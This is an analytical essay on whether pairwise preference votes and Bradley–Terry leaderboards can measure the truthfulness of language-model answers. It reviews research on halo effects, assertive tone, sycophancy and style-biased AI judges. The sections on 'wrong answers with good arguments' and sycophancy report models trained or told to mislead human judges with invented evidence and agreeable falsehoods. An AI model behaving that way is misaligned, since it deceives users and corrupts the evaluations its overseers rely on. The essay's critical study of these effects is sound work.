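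*How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* also warns that leaving out ties makes an evaluation seem better at telling two models apart than it is. The 69% in the example is based on only 26% of the questions, though it looks like a large lead. At that rate, collecting 100 mixed-truth pairs would take about 385 questions.

Without truth labels, nobody knows which pairs contain equally true answers. A tie button doesn't settle this, because a judge might also press it when one answer is truer, the other is clearer, and she can't decide which matters more. *When Rubrics Do Not Decide* (2026) includes a prompt that requires AI judges to answer "tie" both when two responses are equal on every criterion and when each is better on some criterion. When a human voter presses "tie" on Arena, her vote doesn't record which of these she meant.

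### Why comparisons cannot give a rate of falsehood

Now suppose that everything works. The judge is ideal, somebody has identified the mixed-truth pairs, and X wins 18 of them for every 8 that Y wins. That is a ratio of 2.25. It equals the ratio of the two models' odds of being true, which are 0.9 / 0.1 = 9 for X and 0.8 / 0.2 = 4 for Y. The equality holds whenever errors are independent. If pX and pY are the truth rates, then

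pX(1 − pY) / [pY(1 − pX)] = [pX / (1 − pX)] / [pY / (1 − pY)]

*The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model* (2023) derives the same result from a sudden-death shoot-out. Each team takes one shot per round, and a team wins when it scores and the other misses. Rounds in which both score or both miss don't help decide the winner, just as equal-truth pairs don't help decide which model is more truthful. A team's probability of winning is its odds of scoring divided by the sum of both teams' odds. For X that is 9 / (9 + 4), or 69%. The mixed-truth pairs therefore fit the Bradley–Terry model exactly, with each model's strength equal to the logarithm of its odds of giving a true answer.

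However, many different pairs of models have odds in the ratio 2.25. If X gave false answers to 50% of questions, its odds of giving a true answer would be 1. Y's odds would be 1 / 2.25 = 0.44, which means a false answer to about 69% of questions. X would again win 69% of the mixed-truth pairs, so the votes would look the same whether X was wrong on 10% of questions or 50%.

The number of ties would help recover the missing information in this case, since 50% of the pairs would be equal in truth instead of 74%, but it doesn't help in general. If X is false on 80% of questions and Y on 90%, X alone is true on 0.2 × 0.9 = 18% of questions and Y alone on 0.1 × 0.8 = 8%, as before. The remaining 74% are ties. The only change is that 72% of the pairs are now both false and 2% both true, and a tie doesn't distinguish the two. A perfect judge who could call ties would therefore give the same results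 for a pair of mostly reliable models and a pair of mostly unreliable ones.

Bradley–Terry scores have the same limit because they are only relative. Remeli and Hardt acknowledge that their own rankings do "not detect collective incompetence".

Evaluators can supply the missing information by checking answers one at a time against the facts instead of comparing them. If they check a sample of Y's answers and find 20% of them false, Y's odds of giving a true answer are 4. X's odds are then 4 × 2.25 = 9, so X's rate of falsehood must be 10%.

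### When errors cluster on hard questions

The independence assumption is doubtful, because models tend to fail on the same hard questions. Suppose half the questions are easy and neither model gets any of them wrong. On the hard half, X's answer is false 20% of the time and Y's 40%, with independent errors within that half. The overall rates are still 10% and 20%. X's answer alone is now true on 16% of all questions and Y's alone on 6%, while both are false on 4%, twice as many as before.

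The ratio of mixed-truth wins is now 16:6, or about 2.67. This is the correct odds ratio for the hard questions, where the odds of a true answer are 4 for X and 1.5 for Y, but it is higher than the overall odds ratio, which is still 2.25. An evaluator who knew that Y was false on 20% of questions and used the formula would estimate X's rate of false answers at about 8.6% instead of 10%.

The same overall rates allow more extreme patterns. If X errs only where Y also errs, X wins every mixed-truth pair and the ratio is infinite. If the two never err on the same question, X alone is true on 20% and Y alone on 10%, a ratio of 2. The difference between these two shares is always 10 percentage points because it equals the difference between the truth rates. If equal-truth pairs count as ties, an ideal judge's score would therefore be 55% however much the errors overlap.

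Clustering is harmless to the Bradley–Terry form if the gap in ability between the two language models is the same on every question. This condition comes from the Rasch model in educational testing, where the log-odds of a correct response are a person's ability minus the item's difficulty. *Random pairing MLE for estimation of item parameters in Rasch model* (2024) shows that when a person answers exactly one of two items correctly, which one it is follows a Bradley–Terry model. The algebra is the same when two language models answer one question. The question's difficulty cancels out, leaving the gap in ability between the models. If X is better at history and Y at chemistry, the ratio will depend on how many questions of each kind the evaluators included.

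### When both answers are false

When a judge has to choose between two false answers, one of them still wins. One false answer about the Moon was that it does not turn on its axis, so the same half always faces us, and another was that it is bigger than the Earth. Most judges would presumably prefer the first, which at least addresses the question. The record would not distinguish this win from a win by a true answer.

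Pairs in which both answers are false make up only 2% of the total when X gives false answers to 10% of questions and Y to 20%. At rates of 80% and 90%, they make up 72%. If Y still won 70% of these pairs, about half of all comparisons would end with a false answer from Y beating a false answer from X. Training a model on these choices would reward it for giving the more appealing false answer.

A judge may have a good reason to prefer one false answer to another. For example, one may get a date slightly wrong while the other recommends a dangerous dose of a drug. The two-factor model scores both as false (t = 0), so it would attribute her preference to suitability. Even if t could take values between 0 and 1, her vote would not show how much worse the losing answer was.

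Severe errors can therefore have little effect on a ranking. Levtsov and Ustalov (2025), in *Confidence and Stability of Global and Pairwise Scores in NLP Evaluation*, added long random strings to 5% of the outputs of text-generation models. They used automatic measures rather than human judges to decide which output was closer to a reference text. The affected models fell to near the bottom on two measures of average distance from the reference, but the Bradley–Terry ranking stayed largely the same. An output can lose each comparison only once, however bad it is, so the ranking can understate the risk of a model that is usually excellent but occasionally dangerous.

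Arena's "both are bad" button lets voters reject both answers, but they can press it because the answers are unsuitable or because they are false. Voters have also used it more readily over time, even on unchanged models. Chen and colleagues could remove most of this drift by comparing each model with other unchanged models in the same month. This makes the votes comparable over time but doesn't show how many answers were false.

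Analysts sometimes discard these votes. *Why Global LLM Leaderboards Are Misleading* (2026), for example, excludes them from its analysis of Arena data and counts each tie as half a win. Excluding them is reasonable for a relative ranking, but it removes the only one of the four options that records an absolute judgement.

### Is combined quality what users want?

One can object that none of this is a defect, because truth is only one part of a good answer. Y gives false answers to one more question in ten than X does, but its answers are clearer or more complete on nearly all the others, so a person who mostly wants help with recipes and letters could sensibly choose Y. On this view, it is better to let people weigh these qualities for themselves by voting than to have a researcher decide how much clarity makes up for an error. Correcting for presentation can also go too far. Zilinskas and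 colleagues note that a longer answer may be more complete, so adjusting for length can remove real quality. When they adjusted for all 13 features, 36 of 116 models moved by at least ten places, but the adjusted ranking did not agree better with outside tests of capability.

I think the objection succeeds as a defence of preference scores. A 66% win rate for Y is a legitimate measure of which model these voters preferred on these prompts. Compar:IA describes its ranking as a measure of preference, and Zilinskas and colleagues say that such rankings do not directly measure factual accuracy. But it is a mistake to read the 66% as evidence that Y is more truthful, since Y's answers in the example are false twice as often.

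The objection is weaker when voters don't know which answers are false. Someone who notices an error and accepts it for the sake of a clear explanation has made a trade-off, while someone who misses the error might choose differently if told about it. Both cast the same vote, so a preference score can't show how much falsehood people are willing to accept.

The combined score is also not necessarily an average of what the voters value. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, study preference data that omits the reason behind each choice, which they call hidden context. They prove that a Bradley–Terry model fitted to such data ranks options by their Borda count, an option's average probability of beating the others in the pool. The ranking can therefore depend on which options are in the pool.

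Suppose 60% of voters judge only truth, choosing at random if two answers are equally true, and 40% judge only fluency. They compare a true but clumsy answer with a fluent false one, and the true answer wins 60% of the votes. Now add three more false answers, each less fluent than the first but more fluent than the true one. The true answer still wins 60% of the votes against each rival. The most fluent false answer wins only 40% against the true one, but 70% against each of the other three, since it gets half of the truth voters and all of the fluency voters. Its average is (40 + 3 × 70) / 4 = 62.5%, so it now ranks above the true answer, which averages 60%, although no voter has changed her mind.

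The right balance between truth and suitability also depends on the purpose. Someone checking a drug dose should give truth far more weight than someone looking for a birthday poem, but a single score uses the same weights for both. Developers who have separate measures of truth and suitability can choose weights for each use, but they can't recover those measures from the combined score alone.

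## Do human judges confuse falsehood with unsuitability?

Suppose a judge is asked which of two answers about the Moon is more truthful, and she picks a fluent paragraph that contains an error over a five-word answer. She may have overlooked the error (missing), noticed it but given it little weight (discounting), or thought the five-word answer so poor that she assumed it was also wrong (inferring).

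A judge may miss an error, discount it, or infer that an answer is false because it is unsuitable. Only the last is confusion in the strict sense. It is an example of the halo effect, in which a judge's general impression of an answer changes her judgement of one particular quality. The three problems need different remedies. A search engine could help a judge who misses errors, but not one who discounts them. To tell the three apart, researchers need people to judge truth separately from overall quality.

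### Ten kinds of error

Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, had two separate groups of crowdworkers judge the same 900 outputs, which were news summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides written by four language models and, for comparison, by people. One group answered ten yes-or-no questions about each output: whether it was harmful, ungrammatical, repetitive, off topic, badly formatted, factually wrong, inconsistent with the request or inconsistent with itself, whether it refused a reasonable request, and whether it went beyond what a chatbot can do, for example by offering to make a phone call. The other group scored overall quality from 1 to 5, using whatever criteria they thought important.

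The judges saw two outputs at a time but rated each one on an absolute scale, without choosing a winner. These pointwise judgements show more about how people perceive errors than about how they choose between outputs.

Hosking and colleagues estimated how much each type of error lowered the overall score by fitting a Lasso regression, which drops errors that add little to the prediction. Refusals lowered the score most, while factual errors and inconsistency with the request lowered it much less. The regression dropped four types of error, but these were also the rarest, occurring in under 1% of outputs, so any effect would have been hard to detect.

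The low weight on factual errors looks as if judges noticed the errors and discounted them, but it could also arise if judges missed them. Different people gave the scores and marked the errors, so those giving scores may never have noticed the errors. The factual error labels were also not very reliable. On Gwet's AC1, an agreement statistic that corrects for chance as Cohen's kappa does, the markers reached 0.94 for refusal but only 0.64 for factuality. Checking facts takes more work than spotting a refusal. Random mistakes in the labels would make the regression underestimate how much people mind a factual error.

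The group that marked errors then gave an overall score. For almost every type of error, this score correlated more strongly with the errors than the other group's score did. Hosking and colleagues attribute this to priming, in which people who have just looked for particular faults give them more weight. If they are right, the weight a judge gives to truth isn't fixed. However, these correlations are between two ratings by the same person, whose low opinion of an output could have influenced both.

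Evidence from real pairwise choices suggests that people penalise falsehood in some settings. *DecipherPref* (Hu, Song and colleagues, 2023) analysed human judgements of summaries that OpenAI had released, including 5,000 comparisons of summaries of Reddit posts. It used a Bradley–Terry model to rank characteristics of the summaries, such as being short or containing one made-up fact. Each characteristic of the winning summary counted as beating each characteristic of the losing one, except those they shared. Made-up facts were among the least favoured characteristics, along with excessive brevity and straying from the main point. Judges may find it easier to spot an invented detail when they can compare the summary with the original post.

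However, this method can't identify which fault made a summary lose. If a losing summary is both too short and partly invented, the method counts each fault fully as a reason for the loss. Also, GPT-4 rather than a person labeled which facts were made up.

### Good answers to the wrong question

The best evidence for inferring comes from a check that Hosking and colleagues included to see whether their judges were paying attention. It worked as follows:

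1. They took a request and a model's output for it.
2. They paired this output with one that the same model had written for a different request.
3. Judges saw both outputs under the original request and marked the errors in each.

The misplaced output should do badly on relevance. But the same model wrote both outputs, and pairing a how-to guide with a different question doesn't change whether its facts are right. Across many such pairs, the two kinds of output should therefore have about the same rate of factual errors.

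The instructions explicitly told judges to assess factuality regardless of what the request said and to look up facts on Wikipedia or Google. They also told judges to pass correct but irrelevant information on factuality and fail it on relevance.

Judges nevertheless marked the misplaced outputs as less factual and more self-contradictory, although whether a text contradicts itself doesn't depend on the request. Carelessness is an unlikely explanation, because the judges rated the misplaced output below its partner more than 97% of the time and correctly didn't penalise it for repetition, refusal or formatting. Hosking and colleagues suspect that people unconsciously form a first impression of an output, and then assume that a bad output probably contains errors. This is a halo effect, though they don't use the term.

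A more innocent explanation could explain part of the result. If a description of a kettle appears under a request about a toaster, a reader may take "it boils a litre in two minutes" to be about the toaster, which would make it false. This is less plausible for how-to guides, and it doesn't explain the extra self-contradictions. I think the halo effect is the better explanation overall, though it didn't affect every rating. Judges can see whether a text repeats itself, but they have to look up facts, and they may rely more on their impression where checking is harder.

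The test also used answers to the wrong question, which are far less suitable than an answer that is a little curt. It therefore shows that people can mistake irrelevance for falsehood, but not how often they do so with ordinary pairs. Output length gives weaker evidence of confusion. Crowdworkers marked more factual errors in the shortest and longest outputs than in those between. Long outputs contain more claims that could be wrong, but short ones contain fewer, so one would expect them to have fewer errors. Perhaps people held brevity against the short outputs, or perhaps those outputs really were worse.

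Inferring requires a change to the two-factor model, which assumed that suitability and truth affect the choice separately. Suppose that the judge perceives an answer's truth not as t but as t + γ·s, where γ is the strength of the halo effect. The sum in the formula becomes

α·(tA − tB) + (β + αγ)·(sA − sB)

Suitability now affects a judge's choice directly through β and indirectly through αγ, because more suitable answers seem truer to her. A judge who sincerely tries to consider only truth has a β of 0, but suitability still influences her indirectly. With α = 1.25, γ = 0.4 and a difference in suitability of 1, the indirect effect is 0.5. She would then pick the more suitable of two equally true answers about 62% of the time, and would say she picked it for its truth.

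### Confident errors

In a second experiment, Hosking and colleagues varied the tone of the outputs. They gave the models hidden instructions to sound cautious and uncertain, to sound authoritative and persuasive, to write simply, as if to a child, or to write in complex, technical language. There were 1,500 outputs, including a default version for comparison. One group of crowdworkers again marked errors, another scored overall quality, and a third confirmed that the instructions had changed the tone.

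A change of tone might also change how many errors the models made, so the three authors checked 300 outputs for each type of error themselves. The table shows the share of outputs, excluding refusals, in which each group found a factual error.

| Tone | Crowdworkers | Authors | Crowdworkers' rate as a share of the authors' |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default | 4.3% | 20.3% | 21% |
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% | 57% |
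| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% | 9% |
| Simple | 5.1% | 25.0% | 20% |
| Complex | 4.4% | 18.6% | 24% |

If the authors were right, crowdworkers missed most factual errors in outputs with the default tone and nearly all of them in assertive ones. Even if every error the crowdworkers marked was real, they found only about one in eleven in the assertive text. They were allowed to use a search engine, so they either didn't search much or didn't know what to search for. This is strong evidence that crowdworkers missed errors, which makes it harder to interpret the low weight on factual errors in the first experiment as a sign that judges noticed errors but discounted them.

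Crowdworkers found errors about three times as often in cautious outputs as in assertive ones, but the authors found them about twice as often in the assertive ones.

A confident tone may hide faults other than falsehood. In assertive outputs, crowdworkers marked repetition in 1.2% of cases and the authors in 10.5%. With the default tone, the figures were 3.2% and 5.1%. Noticing repetition takes no factual knowledge, so the crowdworkers may have missed it because the assertive answers made a good general impression, which would be a halo effect. Not every impressive style made answers seem more truthful, though, since crowdworkers marked factual errors at nearly the same rate in simple and complex language.

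These results have some weaknesses:

- The authors knew their own hypothesis, and they acknowledge that their labels are not strictly unbiased. If they searched assertive outputs more suspiciously, they would have found more errors there.
- If they spread the 300 outputs evenly, each tone had about 60. The authors' rates for cautious and assertive outputs then differ by about seven outputs, which could be partly chance. The gap between the authors and the crowdworkers on assertive outputs is about twice that.
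- The cautious outputs tended to be shorter and so made fewer claims. Their lower error rate needn't mean that the models were more careful.
- Models told to be cautious refused 24% of requests, compared with 3.5% by default. Leaving out refusals changes which outputs remain, although Hosking and colleagues reached much the same conclusions with them included.

The authors' check also casts doubt on the error labels in the first experiment, which had no such check. Crowdworkers marked factual errors in 8.3% of the texts written by people, compared with 4.2 to 6.9% for the four models. The human writers may have made more errors, or they may just have sounded less sure of themselves.

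Assertive outputs also received better overall scores. The correlation between perceived assertiveness and quality was 0.68, compared with 0.53 for complexity. Hosking and colleagues note that the causation could go in either direction, since good answers might seem more assertive. They also found that Llama 2, which Meta had trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), was more assertive than other models with similar quality scores. Because the models also differed in other ways, they regard this as preliminary evidence that RLHF increases assertiveness more than quality.

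### Wrong answers with good arguments

Crowdworkers may miss errors because they have little reason to look for them. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, gave their judges more reason to look. The judges assessed one output at a time and decided only whether it was correct. For questions about a text, they earned $3 for a right decision and $1.50 for a wrong one. Discounting can't explain much of the judges' error here, because a judge who noticed an error but ignored it would earn less.

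Wen and colleagues compared outputs from before and after RLHF on two tasks, with 250 questions for each. In the reading task, a language model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. Thirty-five experienced readers, many of them teachers, writers or editors, could consult the passage and had three minutes to decide. In the programming task, ten students had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct, and could write and run their own tests.

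After this training, judges accepted far more wrong outputs. On questions that the model got wrong both before and after, the share of wrong answers they accepted rose from 41.0% to 65.1% in one version of the reading task, and from 46.7% to 70.2% in another, where the reward model had learned from Arena votes. For programs it rose from 29.6% to 47.9%. The outputs had hardly become more accurate, and the judges worked just as hard. They used the full three minutes on the reading task both before and after the training, and spent slightly longer on the programs from the trained model (558 seconds compared with 540).

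The judges' comments help explain the reading results. Before training, judges could often spot a wrong argument, for instance because it defended one answer at the start and the other by the end. After training, the arguments were more consistent, and their invented evidence was more convincing. One judge accepted a wrong answer because its "statement and statistics indicate that the answer is correct", but the model had made up the statistics. This one case is not a controlled test of whether citations make people believe an answer, but it shows that apparent evidence can persuade a judge who has no time to check it. The passages averaged about 5,000 tokens, or somewhat under 4,000 words, which few people can read in three minutes.

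A judge who can't check the facts will often do better by picking the better-presented answer than by guessing. An argument that contradicts itself is more likely to be wrong, and in UltraFeedback the more truthful answers also tended to follow instructions better. But judging by presentation works only while better-presented answers tend to be more truthful, and training a model to win people's approval can break that correlation.

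In the programming task, worse presentation made wrong programs harder to detect. After training, the incorrect programs were less readable, so judges stopped trying to follow the logic and relied on their own tests. Those tests were few and simple, and wrong programs could pass all of them. A suitability fault can therefore hide a false answer as well as make a true one look false.

In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026) challenge Wen and colleagues' conclusions about training. They examined the code and found that the reward models for the reading task never received the passage, so these models could hardly reward correct answers. The language model received only a shortened passage, which lacked the necessary information in about 86 to 88% of cases. When the researchers reran the version based on Arena votes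 with the full text, a newer model and some other changes, accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, whereas it had barely changed in the original experiment.

This is a serious problem for the claim that ordinary RLHF teaches models to mislead people, but it matters less for what people can detect. Chandna and colleagues did not repeat the human study, whose judges, unlike the models, could consult the passage. Motivated readers accepted about two-thirds of the models' persuasive wrong answers, regardless of how the models came to write them.

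### Answers that agree with the user

Agreeing with the user usually makes an answer more pleasant to read, and it does no harm if the user is right. If the user is wrong, the more agreeable answer is false. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, studied how people choose in such cases. (Sycophancy is their term for a model seeking human approval in unwanted ways.)

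They collected 266 misconceptions and had a language model write two answers to a user who believed each one. One answer agreed convincingly, and the other corrected the user and explained the mistake. Five crowdworkers chose the better answer in each pair, giving 1,330 choices. Unlike Hosking and colleagues' judges, these crowdworkers were not allowed to check facts. They were also not the users who held the misconceptions, so the agreeable answer didn't flatter them personally.

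People tended to prefer the correction, but less reliably when the misconception was harder. The researchers measured difficulty by the probability Claude 2 assigned to the claim being true. The second-hardest of the eight groups includes the claim about chilli seeds that also appears in TruthfulQA. This pattern suggests that people failed to notice some falsehoods. Someone who recognises a falsehood but doesn't mind it should tolerate easy and hard misconceptions about equally, unless the hard ones also seem less important.

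The experiment probably gives a pessimistic picture of ordinary answers, because the researchers told the model to deceive people, had it write 4,096 versions of each agreeable answer, and used a preference model (also called a reward model) to pick the best. They also warn that some of the supposed misconceptions may be true.

Sharma and colleagues ran a similar test that shows the effect of suitability more clearly, but with an AI judge. This was the preference model for Claude 2, trained on a mixture of human and AI judgements. It preferred the agreeable falsehood to a curt correction, such as "That seems wrong to me", 95% of the time. When the correction came with an explanation, the model usually chose the correction, and even on the hardest misconceptions it picked the falsehood only 45% of the time. Both kinds of correction were true, so the explanation made the difference. People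 might not react as strongly, and the test can't distinguish discounting from inferring because a preference model outputs only a score.

The effect is smaller in existing votes. Sharma and colleagues had GPT-4 compare 15,000 pairs of answers on 23 features, then used these comparisons to predict which answer people had preferred. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the best predictors, but no single feature changed an answer's chance of being preferred by more than about six percentage points. People also tended to prefer more truthful answers, all else equal. However, GPT-4 judged which answers were more truthful, and it may overlook some of the same errors as people do.

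*From Preference Data to Personalization* revisited this question in 2026 using three sets of human preference data, including votes from Arena, and accounted for whether the user's claim was valid. It reports that preferred answers were only somewhat more validating on average, that ties were common, and that the size of the effect differed between datasets. The largest advantages for agreement often occurred where agreeing was appropriate. A preference for agreeable answers is therefore not always a preference for false ones, and the earlier result doesn't show that people generally vote for flattery over truth.

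That study concerns agreement, not confidence, citations or length, so it doesn't settle whether people still miss as many errors in assertive text. Hosking and colleagues, Wen and colleagues, and Sharma and colleagues all tested models from around 2023. Newer models write more accurately and fluently. I expect inferring to matter less when both answers are well written, because the answers differ less in suitability and judges have less to misread. But missing could matter more, since the remaining errors are likely to be harder to notice.

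## Does the confusion change which model ranks as more truthful?

A judge can miss many errors without changing how the models rank. If she misses two in three errors from every model, she still catches more from the model that makes more, and over enough votes that model ranks lower. The ranking goes wrong when her mistakes favour one model, for instance when the less truthful model writes better. To check for this, researchers need questions with known answers, so that they can compare the judge's ranking with a ranking by accuracy.

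### Comparisons without an answer key

Remeli and Hardt did this with AI judges on five benchmarks, or standard sets of test questions. They had 10 to 27 language models answer each set, and removed the options from multiple-choice questions so that the models had to write out their answers. An AI judge was given a question and two answers, without the answer key, and chose the answer it was more confident in. A Bradley–Terry model turned these choices into one ranking, and grading the models' answers against the key produced the other.

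The table gives the results for one judge, gpt-oss-20b, a small open model from OpenAI. A misordered pair is a pair of models that the two rankings put in opposite order, so a random ranking would misorder about half of all pairs. For the last column, the same judge marked each answer separately as correct or incorrect, again without the key.

| Benchmark | Subject | Questions | Models | Misordered pairs, from comparisons | Misordered pairs, from direct grading |
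|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU Pro | Many academic subjects | 492 | 12 | 6.0% | about 4.5% |
| GPQA Diamond | Graduate-level science | 126 | 10 | 8.9% | about 6.5% |
| GSM8K | School mathematics | 1,318 | 27 | 7.4% | about 4.5% |
| BBH | Mixed reasoning tasks | 4,583 | 13 | 7.7% | about 5% |
| SimpleQA | Short factual questions | 500 | 11 | 20% | 38.2% |

On the first four benchmarks, the two rankings had a Spearman correlation above 0.9 (1 means identical rankings, 0 unrelated ones). Remeli and Hardt give this figure in their abstract without limiting it to those four. It can't hold for this judge on SimpleQA, where 20% of model pairs were misordered, too many for a Spearman correlation of 0.9 among 11 models. Their conference slides similarly report a Kendall's tau (another rank correlation) above 0.79 for "All benchmarks", but that is roughly the average over the five benchmarks, and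 the value for SimpleQA is 0.56.

Even so, the result for the other four is impressive, because a judge with no answer key put more than nine in ten pairs of models in the right order. Some of the remaining disagreement may come from the difference in format rather than from the judge's errors. The models' benchmark accuracy was measured on the original multiple-choice questions, and their written answers might rank them differently.

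The choice of models made ranking somewhat easier. Remeli and Hardt dropped models whose accuracy was within one percentage point of another's, which is reasonable because such differences mean little. When they restored these models for GSM8K, the number of models rose from 27 to 41 and the share of misordered pairs from 7.4% to about 9%. Most pairs still differed widely in accuracy, so an average over all pairs is a poor measure of how often models with similar accuracy are misordered.

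### What decided the pairs with equal truth

Almost 58% of the comparisons were equal-truth pairs. Remeli and Hardt also report that mixed-truth pairs made up 26–37% of the total, depending on the benchmark, which would make the equal-truth share even larger, but it is a majority on either figure. When they ranked the models using only equal-truth pairs, they misordered only 16% of pairs of models on average, although one would expect such comparisons to add only noise to a ranking by accuracy, or to reward whichever model writes best. Using only mixed-truth pairs worked better where there were plenty of them, and cut the misordered share to 3.4% on GSM8K and 3.8% on BBH.

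Equal-truth pairs helped partly because the less accurate models also wrote worse answers. Some models failed to stop after their final answer, and either repeated it or invented further questions and answered those too. Remeli and Hardt call this echo. They used an AI model to detect it, which found echo in 65% of answers on BBH. The rate ranged from 0% for GPT-4o to 97.8% for Qwen3-0.6B, a very small model.

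To test whether echo itself affected the judge's choices, they took 500 pairs in which neither answer had echo, and appended the question and answer three more times to one of the two answers. The judge here was o3, a much stronger OpenAI model. It chose answer A 65% of the time in the original pairs, 29% when A had the echo and 81% when B had it.

Among the 108 pairs with exactly one correct answer, the difference between putting the echo in A and putting it in B was only 7 points, down from 52, and could be due to chance. Remeli and Hardt conclude that the judge relies on correctness when it can. However, the margin of error allows an effect of up to 21 points, and a judge that couldn't tell which answer was correct would have had little but the echo to go on.

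Echo makes an answer less suitable, but repeating a true answer doesn't make it false. Taking echo into account improved the ranking only because the models that echoed were usually less accurate. Human judges who infer falsehood from bad presentation rely on the same correlation, but it can't help them compare models that all stop where they should, as GPT-4o did.

### From AI judges to people

No people took part in the study, so how far it applies to them depends on what kind of judge they resemble. SimpleQA gives some idea of how much that matters, because Remeli and Hardt tried five judges on it. The percentages of misordered pairs below follow from their rank correlations. (For gpt-oss-20b this gives 22% rather than the 20% above, a difference of one pair of models.)

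| Judge | Judge's own accuracy on SimpleQA | Misordered pairs, from comparisons | Misordered pairs, from direct grading |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 59.3% | 9% | 2% |
| gemma-3-27b-it | 9.6% | 38% | 16% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 8.8% | 15% | 17% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 4.9% | 22% | 38% |
| phi-4 | 4.5% | 42% | 74% |

The judge that knew the answers produced a good ranking by either method. The others knew very few answers, and their comparisons ranged from quite good to little better than guessing. Most people without a search engine would also know few of the answers, and the study doesn't show which of these weak judges they would resemble.

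Direct grading could also rank the models fairly well even when it missed many wrong answers. Gemma accepted 91.3% of the attempted answers as correct, which is far too many, but the few it rejected came mostly from the weakest models.

Phi-4's 74% is worse than a random ranking because Phi-4 mistook unsuitable answers for false ones. SimpleQA had 2,018 answers that did not attempt the question. Phi-4 marked 76.7% of them as incorrect and recognised only 3.7% as unattempted. It therefore ranked models that admitted ignorance, such as the Claude models, lower even though they had said nothing false in those answers.

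The pairwise judges never saw unattempted answers, because Remeli and Hardt left out every pair that contained one. They kept only about 10,000 of the 27,500 possible pairs from eleven models and 500 questions. Their SimpleQA accuracy measure also counts only attempted questions. These choices are sensible for a study of correctness, but they remove the clearest examples of true but unhelpful answers, so we can't tell from the 20% figure whether comparisons treat cautious models fairly.

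The question differed too, since Arena doesn't ask its voters about correctness. These benchmarks count a response as correct if its final answer is correct, even if it reaches the right number through a false statement, which would make it false under TruthfulQA's definition. A long answer to an open-ended question may contain dozens of statements that could be false and no final answer to check.

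Remeli and Hardt also acknowledge that they did not test models optimised to win comparisons. This gap is serious when the judges are human, because people in the experiment by Wen and colleagues accepted far more wrong answers after the model had learned to win approval.

### A judge that rewarded style

Feuer, Goldblum and colleagues also used AI judges in *Style Outweighs Substance* (2024), but reached a much gloomier conclusion. They used Arena-Hard-Auto, an automated test in which a judge compares a model's answers to 500 varied prompts with those of a fixed baseline, an early version of GPT-4. They asked the judge for an overall verdict and for separate verdicts on correctness, completeness, safety, conciseness and style. Across models, the overall score correlated at 0.999 with the style score and 0.881 with the correctness score, averaged over four judges.

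These correlations don't prove that style decided the outcome, because the judge's verdict on style may simply have followed its overall impression. A second experiment is more telling. Feuer and colleagues altered the answers of the highest-scoring model and measured how much of its score it lost:

| Change to every answer | Loss of score |
|---|---|
| Blander, more repetitive wording | 8% |
| One important fact made wrong | 13% |
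| As short as possible | 63% |
| Sarcastic tone | 96% |

The researchers might make a fact wrong by changing a condition that always held into one that never held. The comparison with sarcasm is a little unfair, because the sarcasm affected the whole answer and the error affected only one part of it. Still, a model with a major error in every answer kept 87% of its score.

Feuer and colleagues also found cases where the judge's ranking disagreed with a ranking by knowledge. They used direct preference optimisation to further train three models that had already learned from example answers. Each model's score on world-knowledge tests fell by 1 to 1.8 points, while its Arena-Hard score rose. In the most extreme case, the knowledge score fell from 23.6 to 21.8 and the Arena-Hard score rose from 18.0 to 40.8. The knowledge tests used different questions, so this doesn't establish that the judged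 answers had become less true, but the judge's scores clearly didn't track the models' knowledge.

The two studies conflict less than their titles suggest. On SimpleQA, Remeli and Hardt's three weakest models got 4–11% of attempted questions right, and their three strongest got 45–54%. Most of the models in Feuer and colleagues' experiments were versions of the same 8-billion-parameter Llama 3, and in the training comparison their knowledge scores ranged only from 21.4 to 25.5. When models differ so little in knowledge, even a modest preference for style can determine their ranking. Feuer and colleagues' judge was also giving an overall preference, with no instruction to put correctness first.

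Their paper also has a little evidence about people. For eight leading models, they compared human votes on Chatbot Arena with HELM and LiveBench, two collections of tests with answer keys. The human votes correlated at 0.68 with HELM and 0.65 with LiveBench, compared with 0.40 and 0.51 for the AI judge. The two collections correlated at 0.94 with each other. This suggests that people tracked tested ability better than the AI judge did, but imperfectly. With only eight models, though, the true value behind the 0.68 correlation could be anywhere from about zero to above 0.9. Both collections also test much besides factual accuracy.

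### Adjusting a leaderboard for style

In the summer of 2024, voters on Chatbot Arena ranked GPT-4o-mini, a small and cheap model, surprisingly high, and Claude lower than many users expected. Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang, in *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, responded by adding presentation to the Bradley–Terry model. With length as the only extra feature, the formula becomes

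P(i beats j) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(θi − θj + γ·z)))

where z is the difference between the lengths of the two answers divided by their sum, and γ is the effect of length on the vote. Dividing by the sum means that 20 extra tokens matter when the answers have 20 and 40 tokens (z = 0.33) but hardly at all when they have 500 and 520 (z = 0.02).

The analyst estimates γ and all the strengths together from the same votes. This is possible because the difference in length varies from prompt to prompt, even between the same two models. If γ were 1 and model i's answers were usually twice as long as j's, z would average about 0.33, and the adjustment would reduce i's lead over j by about 0.33, or 58 points on the Elo scale.

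Li and colleagues corrected for length, headers, bold text and lists, and found that length mattered most. After the correction, GPT-4o-mini and Grok-2-mini dropped below most of the leading models, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude Opus and Llama 3.1 405B rose substantially. On hard prompts, Claude 3.5 Sonnet tied for first place. Other leaderboards make similar corrections, and the one described in Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Tech Report* (2025) also corrects for how long an answer took to load.

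Presentation therefore does affect the order in which human voters place models. It doesn't follow that the adjusted order is an order of truthfulness.

Adjusting for length can remove real quality, including truth, a difficulty Zilinskas and colleagues also raised. Li and colleagues mention reasoning questions, where writing out the steps can make an answer both longer and better. In the example above, the model would lose its 58 points whether the extra words were padding or steps that kept it from making a mistake.

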